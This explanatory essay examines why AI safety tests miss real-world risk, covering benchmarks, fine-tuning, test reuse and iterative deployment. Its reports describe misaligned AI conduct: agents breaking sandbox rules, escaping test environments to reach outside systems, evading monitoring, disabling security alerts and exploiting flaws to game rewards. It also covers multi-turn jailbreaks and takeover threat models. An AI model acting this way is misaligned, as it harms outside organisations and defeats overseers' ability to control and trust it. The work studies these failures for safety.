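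To see how far benchmarks are from real use, she compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity by the words that prompts share and by a language model's numerical representation of their meaning. By both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. The two benchmarks also differed from each other roughly as much as they differed from real use, so neither is evidence that the other represents real use.

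The gap is unsurprising, because most people don't use chatbots to plan crimes. Kaur cautions that her real prompts are a sample of ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't cover attack traffic. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary prompts and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and she knows of no public one. She thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Her similarity scores don't provide a value for *e* either, since a prompt can have unfamiliar wording without posing a new danger.

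### New versions and fine-tuning

A new version of a model can behave very differently from the last. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, a test that gives a model routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computer environment) and leaves something useful just outside it. Claude Mythos 5 broke the rules 25.8% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 12.7%. The newest models broke them between 0.6% and 1.6% of the time, which Anthropic attributes to extra training.

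That is good news, unless the newer models are just better at recognising the trap. But predictions for later versions based on the Mythos 5 result would have been wrong by a factor of two for the next version and at least 16 for the newest. The next large change may not be an improvement.

Customers also change models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on the customers' own examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested the effect on two small models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, sentiment labels or code made attacks on the models succeed more often, and mixing in harmful examples made the problem worse. The effect may be larger or smaller in today's frontier models, which are much bigger and have had different safety training.

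*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for the effect. One is that safety training mainly shapes the first few words of an answer. Another is that the effects of safety training depend on a small part of the model's parameters, which later training can easily disturb. If either is right, a model can lose the effects of its safety training while keeping all the abilities its owner cares about.

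The owner of a fine-tuned model might not notice that it has become less safe. In the experiments behind *SPQR* (2025), harmful behaviour returned after fine-tuning, but the models often followed prompts as well as before, and their output was as good or better. An owner who checked only whether the model did its new job would have considered the training a success. *SPQR* concludes that evaluation at release is not enough, and that developers should also test whether safety survives routine fine-tuning.

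### Tools, instructions and longer tasks

A system can change even when its model stays the same, for example when a business changes the system prompt, the instructions it gives the model before a user's first message. In Siren, recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox, or reached or tried to reach what was there, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. (This measure differs from the one behind the version figures.) When a few sentences in the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate dropped to about 2% or less. Both rates therefore depend on the system prompt, which each business writes for itself, as well as on the model.

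Tools let a model act on a misunderstanding. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A chatbot without tools that misread the instruction in the same way could have done no worse than write a confused reply.

The British AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 live internet access during a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the 21% rate may not hold for a public product that has them. A test with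 no internet connection could not have led to such harm, whatever the model was inclined to do.

For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends testing the whole system as well as the model, before, during and after launch (*Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*). This is sound advice, but the developer sees only some of the systems that businesses build on its model. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, partly because a model's capabilities depend on the tools and software around it. They add that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

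The risk of harm also depends on the length of the task. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, independently of the other steps. A 20-step task then has a 2% chance of including a harmful step, while a 500-step task has a 39% chance. Evaluators who tested only short tasks would report a harm rate about 20 times too low for the long ones, even though the agent had not changed. Memory also makes testing harder, because an assistant that keeps notes from earlier sessions starts each new task with material that no evaluator has seen.

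### Users who escalate and attackers who adapt

Many benchmarks score a model's answer to a single message, but a user can build up to a harmful request over several messages. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's research in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent on its own, but the whole conversation shows that the user wants to target vulnerable people.

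Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, tested agents built on several leading models in 176 scenarios. They used STING, a program that breaks a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests and adapts them as the conversation goes on. For some models, agents completed the harmful task about twice as often as in single-message tests, according to Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*. Passing single-message tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist an attacker who persists over several messages.

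The same study found that agents' completion rates were very similar in all seven languages the EPFL team tried. Earlier work had suggested that translating a request into a language with little training data could get round a model's safeguards, and the team had expected the same of agents. So a change in how people use a model will not always undo a test result, and evaluators can find out by experiment which changes matter.

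Attackers also learn from a system's defences. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) estimates that a fraud-detection model can lose half its advantage over a crude method in less than a year, because fraudsters change their behaviour in response. The estimate is illustrative and concerns a different kind of model, but it suggests that a test of safeguards against deliberate attack should have an expiry date, even if the developer changes nothing.

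Attackers change as well. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted a spying campaign in which suspected state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that by September 2026 criminal groups and politically motivated hackers were running similar campaigns. A test that imitated the 2025 attackers might have left out some of these groups' methods.

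Developers can automate the search for new attacks. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many serious ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding them. It compared an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September and declared the goal complete in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Such a system can attack each new version of a safeguard soon after engineers build it. However, Anthropic compared the system with bounty participants, and it expects to face more sophisticated attackers.

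### Many agents at once

Evidence about groups of agents is harder to find. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that in July several OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now tests whether its agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

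Using more agents would raise the risk of serious harm even if they never interacted. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious harm during a task, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. Agents that exchange messages are not independent, because one can treat another's mistake as an instruction, and a harmful idea could spread from a single agent to all of them. Tests on one agent at a time cannot measure how easily mistakes and harmful ideas spread, however many trials they include.

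### What Anthropic recommends

When a developer says a new model is safer than the last, the developer means that the model did better on tests that somebody built. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) acknowledges this, saying that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". For Anthropic, a safety evaluation measures how inclined a model is to cause or contribute to harm and how severe the harm would be, not what the model is able to do.

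Several of Anthropic's recommendations would reduce the share of use that goes untested. It suggests that a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, so that conversations can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Anthropic also recommends that testers keep writing new and varied questions, because the old ones may have been in a model's training data, and that they involve specialists such as psychologists and biologists, who know what realistic requests and good answers look like.

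Other recommendations concern scoring. Anthropic wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusal rate while failing a person in crisis. It also wants them to check AI graders against human experts, because a grader may favour long answers or pass a harmful one that includes a warning. These steps make *u* more trustworthy but do not change *e*.

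Small details of a test, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, can change its result. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic therefore asks developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their set-up so that others can reproduce the test. Developers also need this record after an update, because without it nobody can tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the test.

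Anthropic has made some of its own tests less like real use. After its models reached real companies' systems, it temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. Tests of web search continue under real-time monitoring. The pause was sensible because evaluations should not harm outsiders. But customers still connect models to the live internet, and Anthropic will learn less in advance about how the models behave there.

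### Testing against the clock

Rerunning a test after each change takes time and money. The evaluators who spoke to Axios in July 2026 had less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, and larger tests were using more and more computing power. Leading models also score so highly on routine hacking tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them, which is why Cisco built its own benchmark.

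Harder tests can be very expensive to build. Somebody asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose much of its value as a test once it became public. One frontier AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, which would be cheaper but is hard to recommend after the events of this summer.

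Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to the fact that testing is voluntary, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies they test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that testing just before release is too late anyway, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests.

Anthropic has since given a METR team access like an employee's, starting in October, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the terms. A team inside the company can start work before a release date is set, which should ease the shortage of time.

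ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If this cut the time between versions from 16 weeks to eight, an independent evaluation of 20 business days would take up half of that time instead of a quarter.

An early attempt to work out what such delays do to estimates of danger came from Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their mathematical model puts danger on a single scale and takes the highest level that any test has detected as the estimate. Because a test can miss a danger but never invents one, the estimate is always too low or exactly right. Let *k* be the sensitivity of the tests. If *k* is the same at every level, the chance that they have still not detected a crossing once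 the AI system is *d* levels past a danger threshold is

exp(−*kd*)

If the sensitivity *k* is 0.5 and a system is five levels past the threshold, the chance of having missed the crossing is about 8%. If evaluators run out of time to build tests for the higher levels, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 from one level above the threshold, that chance rises to exp(−0.5 − 0.4), or about 41%. The average underestimate also grows, because with constant sensitivity it settles at about 1/*k* levels.

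Bova and colleagues argued that competition would produce this pattern. Developers fund good tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for releasing early increase. The estimates stay accurate while the original tests last, but then the error grows suddenly, just when people believe they understand the danger. Starting late also costs more, because evaluators have to build the same tests in less time and with less information about the trend. Bova and colleagues recommended funding tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe levels at the same time.

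Their numbers are only illustrations, and they warned that their assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers cannot all be ranked on one scale, and real tests raise false alarms. Still, the saturation of hacking tests in 2026 is what we would expect if there were a shortage of harder tests.

### What reruns and monitoring can catch

Old test results can still be useful after a change. Scores in OpenAI's warnings test, for example, still helped to rank models by their behaviour in real use. OpenAI also keeps fixed tests for known failures and runs them on each new generation of models to catch any failures that return. A developer can rerun an existing test automatically, including on a model that a customer has fine-tuned. Rerunning tests deals fairly well with new versions and fine-tuning, provided that whoever trains the model runs them.

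Reruns can also use real conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has a new model continue from the same point. For tasks with tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses based on recorded ones. Using real conversations lowers *e* directly, because the prompts come from users rather than benchmark writers. But simulated tools can contain inconsistencies that reveal that it is a test, and past conversations don't include new uses that people will invent later.

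Monitoring is the main way to notice these changes. Zhang and colleagues have Claude assess each conversation for signs of misuse right after it responds. On one recent model, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed and that no test before release could have found.

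The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harm that both miss. As with the deception probes, a 1% false alarm rate still leaves many false alarms to sort through. Monitoring also only works on records that somebody examines. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search missed the January break-in, which staff found when they were assembling transcripts for METR and noticed a set that the search had left out.

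Monitoring is best at detecting gradual or widespread changes in users and attackers, because these leave many traces. It works less well for groups of agents whose separate conversations each look harmless. Developers cannot monitor a model that others run on their own computers using public or stolen weights. OpenAI notes that rare failures may take a long time to appear in ordinary use, and that some are too serious to wait for. If a model gave a user a working recipe for a pathogen, the company might detect it a second later and block the account, but the user would already have the recipe.

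## Does testing, fixing and testing again lead to a safe system?

When testers find a harmful answer, the developer usually changes the model and tests it again. Engineers have made other products much safer this way. In the 1850s, as many as one in four iron railway bridges fell down until engineers discovered the reason, according to Hatton's *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (2001). In 1879 a gale blew down the Tay Bridge in Scotland, killing 75 people on a train, and the engineers who then built the Forth Bridge made it far stronger than it needed to be. Bridges now almost never fail repeatedly for the same reason.

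An AI developer can expect the same cycle of testing and fixing to work well at first. How much safer it can make the system depends on how rare the remaining faults are and whether the later tests are still fair.

### Why the first fixes help most

Software engineers call the improvement from finding and removing faults "reliability growth". Each fault makes a program fail at some rate, so removing it lowers the program's failure rate by that amount. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system under test. After its 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and they estimated that it would run for another 289 on average before failing again. After its 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units, nearly 12 times as long, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054.

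Returns diminish because testers tend to find the most frequently triggered weaknesses first. Suppose a model has one weakness triggered by 1 in 100 requests, ten each triggered by 1 in 10,000, and a thousand each triggered by 1 in a million. Each trigger produces a harmful answer, and the developer fixes every weakness that appears in testing without causing new ones.

| Random trials so far | Weaknesses fixed, on average | Harm rate that remains |
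|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.19% |
| 100,000 | 106 | 0.09% |
| 1,000,000 | 643 | 0.037% |

Three fixes made during the first thousand trials remove more than four fifths of the harm, but about a hundred more fixes over the next 99,000 trials only halve what is left.

Ed Adams found a similar pattern in a 1984 study of faults in IBM's mainframe software. About 2% of the faults caused most of the failures, while about a third would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. Adams concluded that typical users of mature software would do better to correct most faults after they caused trouble than to install every fix in advance.

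A fault that rare still matters if enough copies of the program are running. On 5,000 machines it would cause an error about once a year.

A short calculation shows how much can remain after a given amount of testing. If a fault causes a share λ of random tests to fail, the chance that it survives *t* tests is about e^(−λ*t*). Its expected contribution to the failure rate is then

λe^(−λ*t*)

This is largest when λ is 1/*t*, where it is about 0.37/*t*. Testers have probably removed faults much more common than that, and much rarer ones rarely cause failures. A program that started with *N* faults can therefore have an expected failure rate of up to 0.37*N*/*t*. With 1,000 faults and a million tests, that is 0.037%, as in the last row of the table.

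In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball argue that large programs usually come close to this kind of limit, with a failure rate that falls only as *k*/*t* for some constant *k*. Adams's data fit this pattern. If engineers want a program to run for 10,000 hours between failures, they have to test it for at least 10,000 hours, and usually longer.

These formulas apply only loosely to an AI model, because its faults are not separate bugs in its code. Training a model to refuse a few harmful requests might teach it to refuse a whole class of them, and it would then improve faster than the formulas predict. But the same training could worsen behaviour that had been fine.

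Bad fixes are common even in ordinary software. Hatton cites a finding that one in seven corrections was faulty. Linger writes in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* that the worst errors usually came from fixes to other errors, and that some products reached a steady state in which programmers introduced new errors as fast as they removed old ones. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad fix could do any amount of damage. Engineers can trust a fix only after the program has run for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

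A developer who needs almost 30,000 refusals in a row may get a harmful answer after 29,000. If the developer then retrains the model, another 1,000 refusals are not enough, because the earlier 29,000 came from a different model. Those refusals count only to the extent that the retraining did not change the relevant behaviour.

### How the cycle can spoil its own evidence

A developer can also fix the failures in a test without making the model much safer. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of fraud requests because of 200 weaknesses, each of which affects a different 1 in 10,000 requests. A test of 520 prompts will produce about ten harmful answers. When the developer corrects those ten weaknesses and repeats the test, the model refuses every prompt.

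The true harm rate is 1.9%, because 190 of the weaknesses remain, but applying the rule of three to this clean result would put it below 0.57%. The model would probably give about ten harmful answers again if the developer tested it on 520 new prompts. A broader fix, such as teaching the model to recognise fraud in general, would produce the same clean result on the old prompts, so the developer would need new prompts to tell which kind of fix it had made.

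Training can reward a model for getting a good score in the wrong way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but instead exploited a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success. During one training run, OpenAI's agents increasingly learned to look for such shortcuts when their proper tools were missing or broken. A developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the agents were getting better at the task.

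When the fault is deception, even testing with new prompts may not be enough. If testers catch a model deceiving them less often after further training, it may only have become better at hiding its deception. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, compares this to professional cycling, where Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals failed drug tests. Investigators later concluded that he had led a very sophisticated doping programme.

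Reusing a test can make its results less reliable even if the developer never trains on its items. Machine-learning researchers usually keep some data out of training, as a "holdout" set, to check how well a model works on new cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that this check is sound as long as nobody has used the holdout set to choose the model. In practice, researchers use the set many times and each result influences what they try next, so the final model partly reflects chance features of that set.

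The statistician David Freedman ran a simulation in which the variables had no real relationship to the result. An analyst who picked out the variables that looked significant, and then reanalysed them using the same data, would wrongly conclude that the relationships were real.

Dwork and colleagues also give a way to correct for reusing a test. If earlier results from the test could have taken at most 2^*k* different forms, the chance that the next result is misleading is at most 2^*k* times what it would be on new data. Suppose a developer has tested ten earlier versions of a model on the same 520 prompts, and learned only whether each version passed. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sequences of verdicts. To keep 95% confidence whichever sequence occurred, the developer has to divide the 5% allowance for error by 1,024. If the next version has no failures, the upper bound on its failure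 rate is then about 1.9% instead of 0.57%.

If the developer also saw which prompts each version failed, a single earlier test could have had 2^520 different results, and the guarantee would be worthless. This is a worst case. The developer might not have adapted the model much to those results, but nobody could tell from the final score whether they had.

### Choosing the variant that passes

A developer often trains several variants of a model and releases the one that tests best. As calculated earlier, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a clean result on 520 prompts. Suppose all five variants have that harm rate, and their results are independent. The chance that at least one of them passes is

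1 − (1 − 0.594)⁵ ≈ 0.99

So the developer is almost certain to have a variant with a clean result. It is exactly as risky as the other four.

If all five variants had half that harm rate, there would be a 99.9% chance of at least one passing. Someone who hears only that a variant passed should therefore lower the odds of the higher rate by about 1%. A clean result from a single planned test would have lowered them by 23%.

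Real variants are often similar and tend to fail on the same prompts, which lowers the chance that at least one of them passes from 99% towards 59%. Selection also matters less for common harms. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a single variant has about a 0.5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of five passes is about 2.7%, so a clean result is still strong evidence. Selection mainly weakens the evidence about rare harms, for which the test was already weak.

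People outside the company can make the correction only if the developer reports how many variants it tried. The correction requires fairly little extra testing. With one variant, about 3,000 clean trials are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. With five variants, each would need about 4,600.

### Keeping some tests fresh

The simplest remedy is to keep a test secret and use it once, after all the fixing is done. If the chosen variant is tested on 520 new prompts, its chance of a clean result returns to 59%. However, a developer who dislikes the result will want to fix the model and test it again, and by then the test is no longer new. Few experts can write good prompts about weapons or hacking, so evaluators can't replace the whole set each time.

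Dwork and colleagues designed a safer way to reuse a holdout set. Developers measure a model on their own data, then use a program to check whether the holdout set gives a similar result. The program only confirms the match if there is one, and otherwise returns the holdout result with random noise added. Because each answer reveals so little about the holdout set, developers can use the set for a very large number of checks, provided that their own figures are not wrong too often.

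A developer who learns only that a model failed can't do much to repair it. Evaluators who describe the failures in detail help the developer fix them, but can then no longer rely on the same test to check the repaired model. One compromise is to use two sets of prompts and discuss failures only from the first.

Before testing starts, a developer can also write down the pass mark, the scoring rule, the number of variants and what it will do after a failure. This prevents it from changing the scoring rule once it knows the score. It works only if somebody can check that the developer has reported every run, and the criteria may still be poor.

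Fresh evaluators help because people tend to test what they know about. Brady and colleagues observed that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, but another tester who takes over the same software often finds several important bugs quickly. They recommend that different testers work in parallel. In the method Linger describes, programmers never run their own code. A separate team tests it by imitating expected use and sends it back if the quality is too low.

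New testers may share the assumptions of earlier ones, so two red teams that have read the same papers and use the same tools could miss the same weakness. None of these remedies helps if the test prompts are unlike real use.

### Release as a further trial

No test fully reproduces real use, so a developer might treat release itself as the next test. OpenAI calls its version of this policy iterative deployment. It releases increasingly capable systems one after another, studies how people use and abuse each one, and applies the lessons to the next. The company has long argued that developers cannot foresee every use in the laboratory, and that gradual releases give people and governments time to adapt.

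A test of 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing a weakness that affects one request in a million, but the same weakness may appear every day in a widely used chatbot. Requests to a deployed chatbot also come from real users, so there is no need to show that they resemble real use.

Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives his personal views in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so that what developers learn now will still apply. He doubts that a safety method with no sign of working on today's models will work on later ones.

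He also thinks detecting misuse is more important than preventing it, because an attacker has to get past a model's refusals only once but has to escape detection every time. If monitoring had an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 0.5% chance of escaping. Monitoring also lets a developer learn about new dangers from real use, ideally before they do large-scale damage.

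A policy of testing, fixing and testing again depends on failures being small enough to recover from. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, at release and in later monitoring, so that if one fails, the harm is limited.

Learning from failures is riskier the more failures a developer needs. Suppose a company needs 20 serious failures to make its systems acceptably safe, and each has a 1% chance of being a disaster that nobody can undo. The chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If safeguards reduced the 1% to 0.1%, it would be about 2%. Nobody knows the real figures, but in this example containing each failure matters at least as much as learning from it.

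### The argument that there may be only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want AI companies to stop building more capable systems, argue that developers cannot learn from failure in the most important case. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development at the point where an AI system could kill everyone or resist correction. Developers can run experiments and survive their mistakes before that point, but the methods that keep AI systems aligned with human interests must already work once they pass it. On this view, passing that point would be what Rittel and Webber call a "one-shot operation" for the whole world.

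No experiment run before an AI system could take over quite reproduces the situation once it can. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would make a good dictator of the country by making him mock dictator of a town. This would not be a good test, because Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could throw him out, whereas a real dictator could send the army to intimidate parliament.

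They consider several ways around this:

- Developers could trick a system into believing that it had a chance to take over. But a system that they can fool is less capable than the one they are worried about. Being told about a weapon also differs from having built one.
- Researchers could read the system's internal states to predict what it would do. The prediction would rely on a theory of how those states change as the system becomes more capable, and nobody could test that theory in advance.
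- Several very capable systems could watch one another. This arrangement, too, would have to work the first time it mattered.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that engineers have sometimes got space probes right on the first attempt, without a full rehearsal, because they had strong theories and robust tools. They think AI researchers have neither. Even a very successful theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics was accurate for many purposes, with only small anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury, but it would be badly wrong for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light.

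Karnofsky makes a similar argument with less certainty. He wishes AI safety research were like car safety research, in which a test crash gives a good idea of what happens in a real one, and the worst result is usually a few accidents followed by a recall. But he compares developers to King Lear, who gave his kingdom to the two daughters who flattered him and learned what they were like only after they had power over him. An AI system might likewise behave well while people control it, and nobody can cleanly test what it would do once they no longer do.

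One of Karnofsky's other worries has become less pressing. In 2022 he wrote that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to deceive and manipulate people in the ways he wanted to study, so research on them was like testing human medicines on mice. He expected this problem to be temporary, and researchers can now study deception in released systems, such as the OpenAI models that distorted or withheld information in tests.

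The argument is strongest as a reason to doubt tests in which the system has no chance to take over. If the system behaves well only because it lacks that chance, more such tests will not reveal this. But the argument doesn't show that the system would behave badly if it could take over. That depends on how far good behaviour in ordinary situations extends to new ones, which is an open question. The argument also applies only to disasters that nobody can correct. If a company releases a model that helps fraudsters, for example, it can still fix the model.

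The answer depends a lot on whether there will be a single moment at which everything changes. Barak expects AI abilities to grow unevenly, without such a moment, and he thinks humanity could survive a superintelligence that did not share human aims. If he is right, developers may be able to learn from many partial failures by systems that have gained real but limited power.

Repeated testing and fixing would help much less if a harmful system could recognise that its power was still too limited. It might pass up every small opportunity to do harm and wait for a large one, so its record until then would look perfect. The approach therefore depends mainly on whether systems with harmful aims would start to act on them while people could still respond. Gradual progress makes that more likely but does not guarantee it.

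### What aviation learned from accidents

Aviation seems to show that people can make a very dangerous technology safe by learning from its failures. Barak reports that modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights. To establish that rate by testing alone, an airline would need about 48 million flights without a fatal accident. Airlines gathered this evidence by carrying passengers, and investigators learned from the crashes.

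Over 50 years, deaths per passenger kilometre in air travel fell to roughly a hundredth of their earlier level. The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that airliners are reliable largely because manufacturers were reluctant to depart from proven designs and had decades of accidents to study. What engineers learned from an accident in one aircraft applied to thousands of similar ones, and still applied when the next model came out.

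Hatton makes the same point about engineering more generally. To stop failures from recurring, engineers need to analyse a technology patiently while it changes fairly slowly, and he thought software changed too fast for this. Littlewood and Strigini also note that engineers often use software to build radically new systems, so they can learn little from earlier designs.

Frontier AI differs from aviation in ways that weaken the case for iterative deployment. Barak, who supports learning from deployment, gives two. He thinks AI developers do not have 50 years, because AI could go from the equivalent of a bicycle to that of a spaceship in about ten. They also have no single outcome to track, comparable to whether an aircraft landed safely, because a general-purpose system can go wrong in as many ways as people can use it. A third difference is that a takeover by AI systems might prevent people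 from investigating the failure and withdrawing similar systems, whereas after an air crash investigators can still examine the wreckage and airlines can ground other aircraft of the same type.

The comparison with aircraft also counts somewhat against Yudkowsky and Soares. Engineers made airliners safer by using good theories of many parts, making limited changes and correcting their mistakes. They could not prove in advance that airliners would become as safe as they are now, and they did not need a complete theory of every possible failure. AI developers might be able to do something similar if AI systems became more capable in small steps and their failures stayed small.

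Developers could create some of these conditions themselves. They could keep a model and its safeguards unchanged for longer, alter fewer things at once and share reports of failures with their competitors. Each of these changes would make experience with one system more useful for the next. But a company that did this alone would fall behind its rivals.

### When a test causes harm

Testing itself failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. The models were taking part in hacking evaluations with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. In a well-isolated environment, this should be a "safe to fail" experiment of the kind Snowden and Boone recommend, but the isolation failed, and the models also gained access to some of OpenAI's internal systems and to those of other companies.

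Axios reports that around the end of May an OpenAI team had seen agents communicating in an unintended way, and had found some of them using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity. The staff on duty investigated and decided that the evaluation did not have to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

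This incident gives some support to both sides of the argument about second tries. The agents did not wait for a perfect opportunity, and OpenAI says they were trying to complete their evaluations. They left evidence, investigators worked out what had happened, and the company had a chance to improve its controls, which is how defenders of iterative deployment expect learning to work. But people had seen the danger weeks earlier and let the test continue. A warning helps only if somebody recognises it and is prepared to stop, and a more capable system might not give one.

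Other tests had outside consequences too. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) said two of its external testing partners had identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries. In *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*, Morris lists further cases involving models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In some of them, people discovered the activity only afterwards.

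OpenAI first responded by slowing reinforcement learning, in which models improve through feedback, for its latest models. The slowdown lasted about two weeks while the company added security measures (Le360, *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test*). OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra. These measures did not prevent another incident in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

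During this second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. The company also blocked internet access, and it resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

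Outside reviewers also found problems. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The pilot review is a good example of what fresh testers can add, though it does not show that the overhaul failed, because it was carried out earlier in the year. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the repairs.

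Evaluators are also changing how they test. Morris reports that OpenAI was considering requirements for outside testers, including rules on when to stop an evaluation, and that the British AI Security Institute was reviewing its use of real internet access. Experts recommended physically separating test networks from the internet and from companies' working systems. This should prevent many accidents, but it makes the tests less realistic. More capable models need harder and more realistic tests, which give evaluators more chances to make configuration mistakes.

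## Who decides what is safe enough?

Even a developer that knew a model's exact harm rate in use would still have to decide whether the rate was low enough. The claim that it is low enough is the acceptability claim, and no test result can establish it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, observe that even when statistics are plentiful, as they are for car accidents, facts alone cannot settle a policy, and somebody eventually has to use judgment.

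The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide to deciding "how safe is safe enough". The same researchers published a book on the question, *Acceptable Risk*, in 1981. They argue that people accept or reject whole options, including the benefits, rather than risks alone. A patient may accept a 1% chance of dying in an operation that will probably save her life, but refuse the same risk for a cosmetic operation. Whether an AI system's rate of harm is acceptable therefore also depends on what the system offers and what people could do instead.

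### Questions that science cannot answer

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the word "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. One of his examples in *Science and Trans-Science* is the effect of low doses of radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that American standards then allowed for people near a nuclear plant, would raise the mutation rate by half a percent. Checking this directly with 95% confidence would require about 8 billion mice.

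Weinberg gives three reasons why a question may be beyond science. The experiment may cost too much, as with the mice. The subject may vary too much, as when President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis. Or the question may be about what is valuable instead of what is true.

Frontier AI raises questions of all these kinds. It would cost too much to test directly whether a model gives out a usable recipe for a pathogen once in a billion requests. What a hostile government would do with a stolen model depends on the decisions of a few people. Deciding whether faster medical research is worth a slightly higher risk of a pandemic requires a value judgment.

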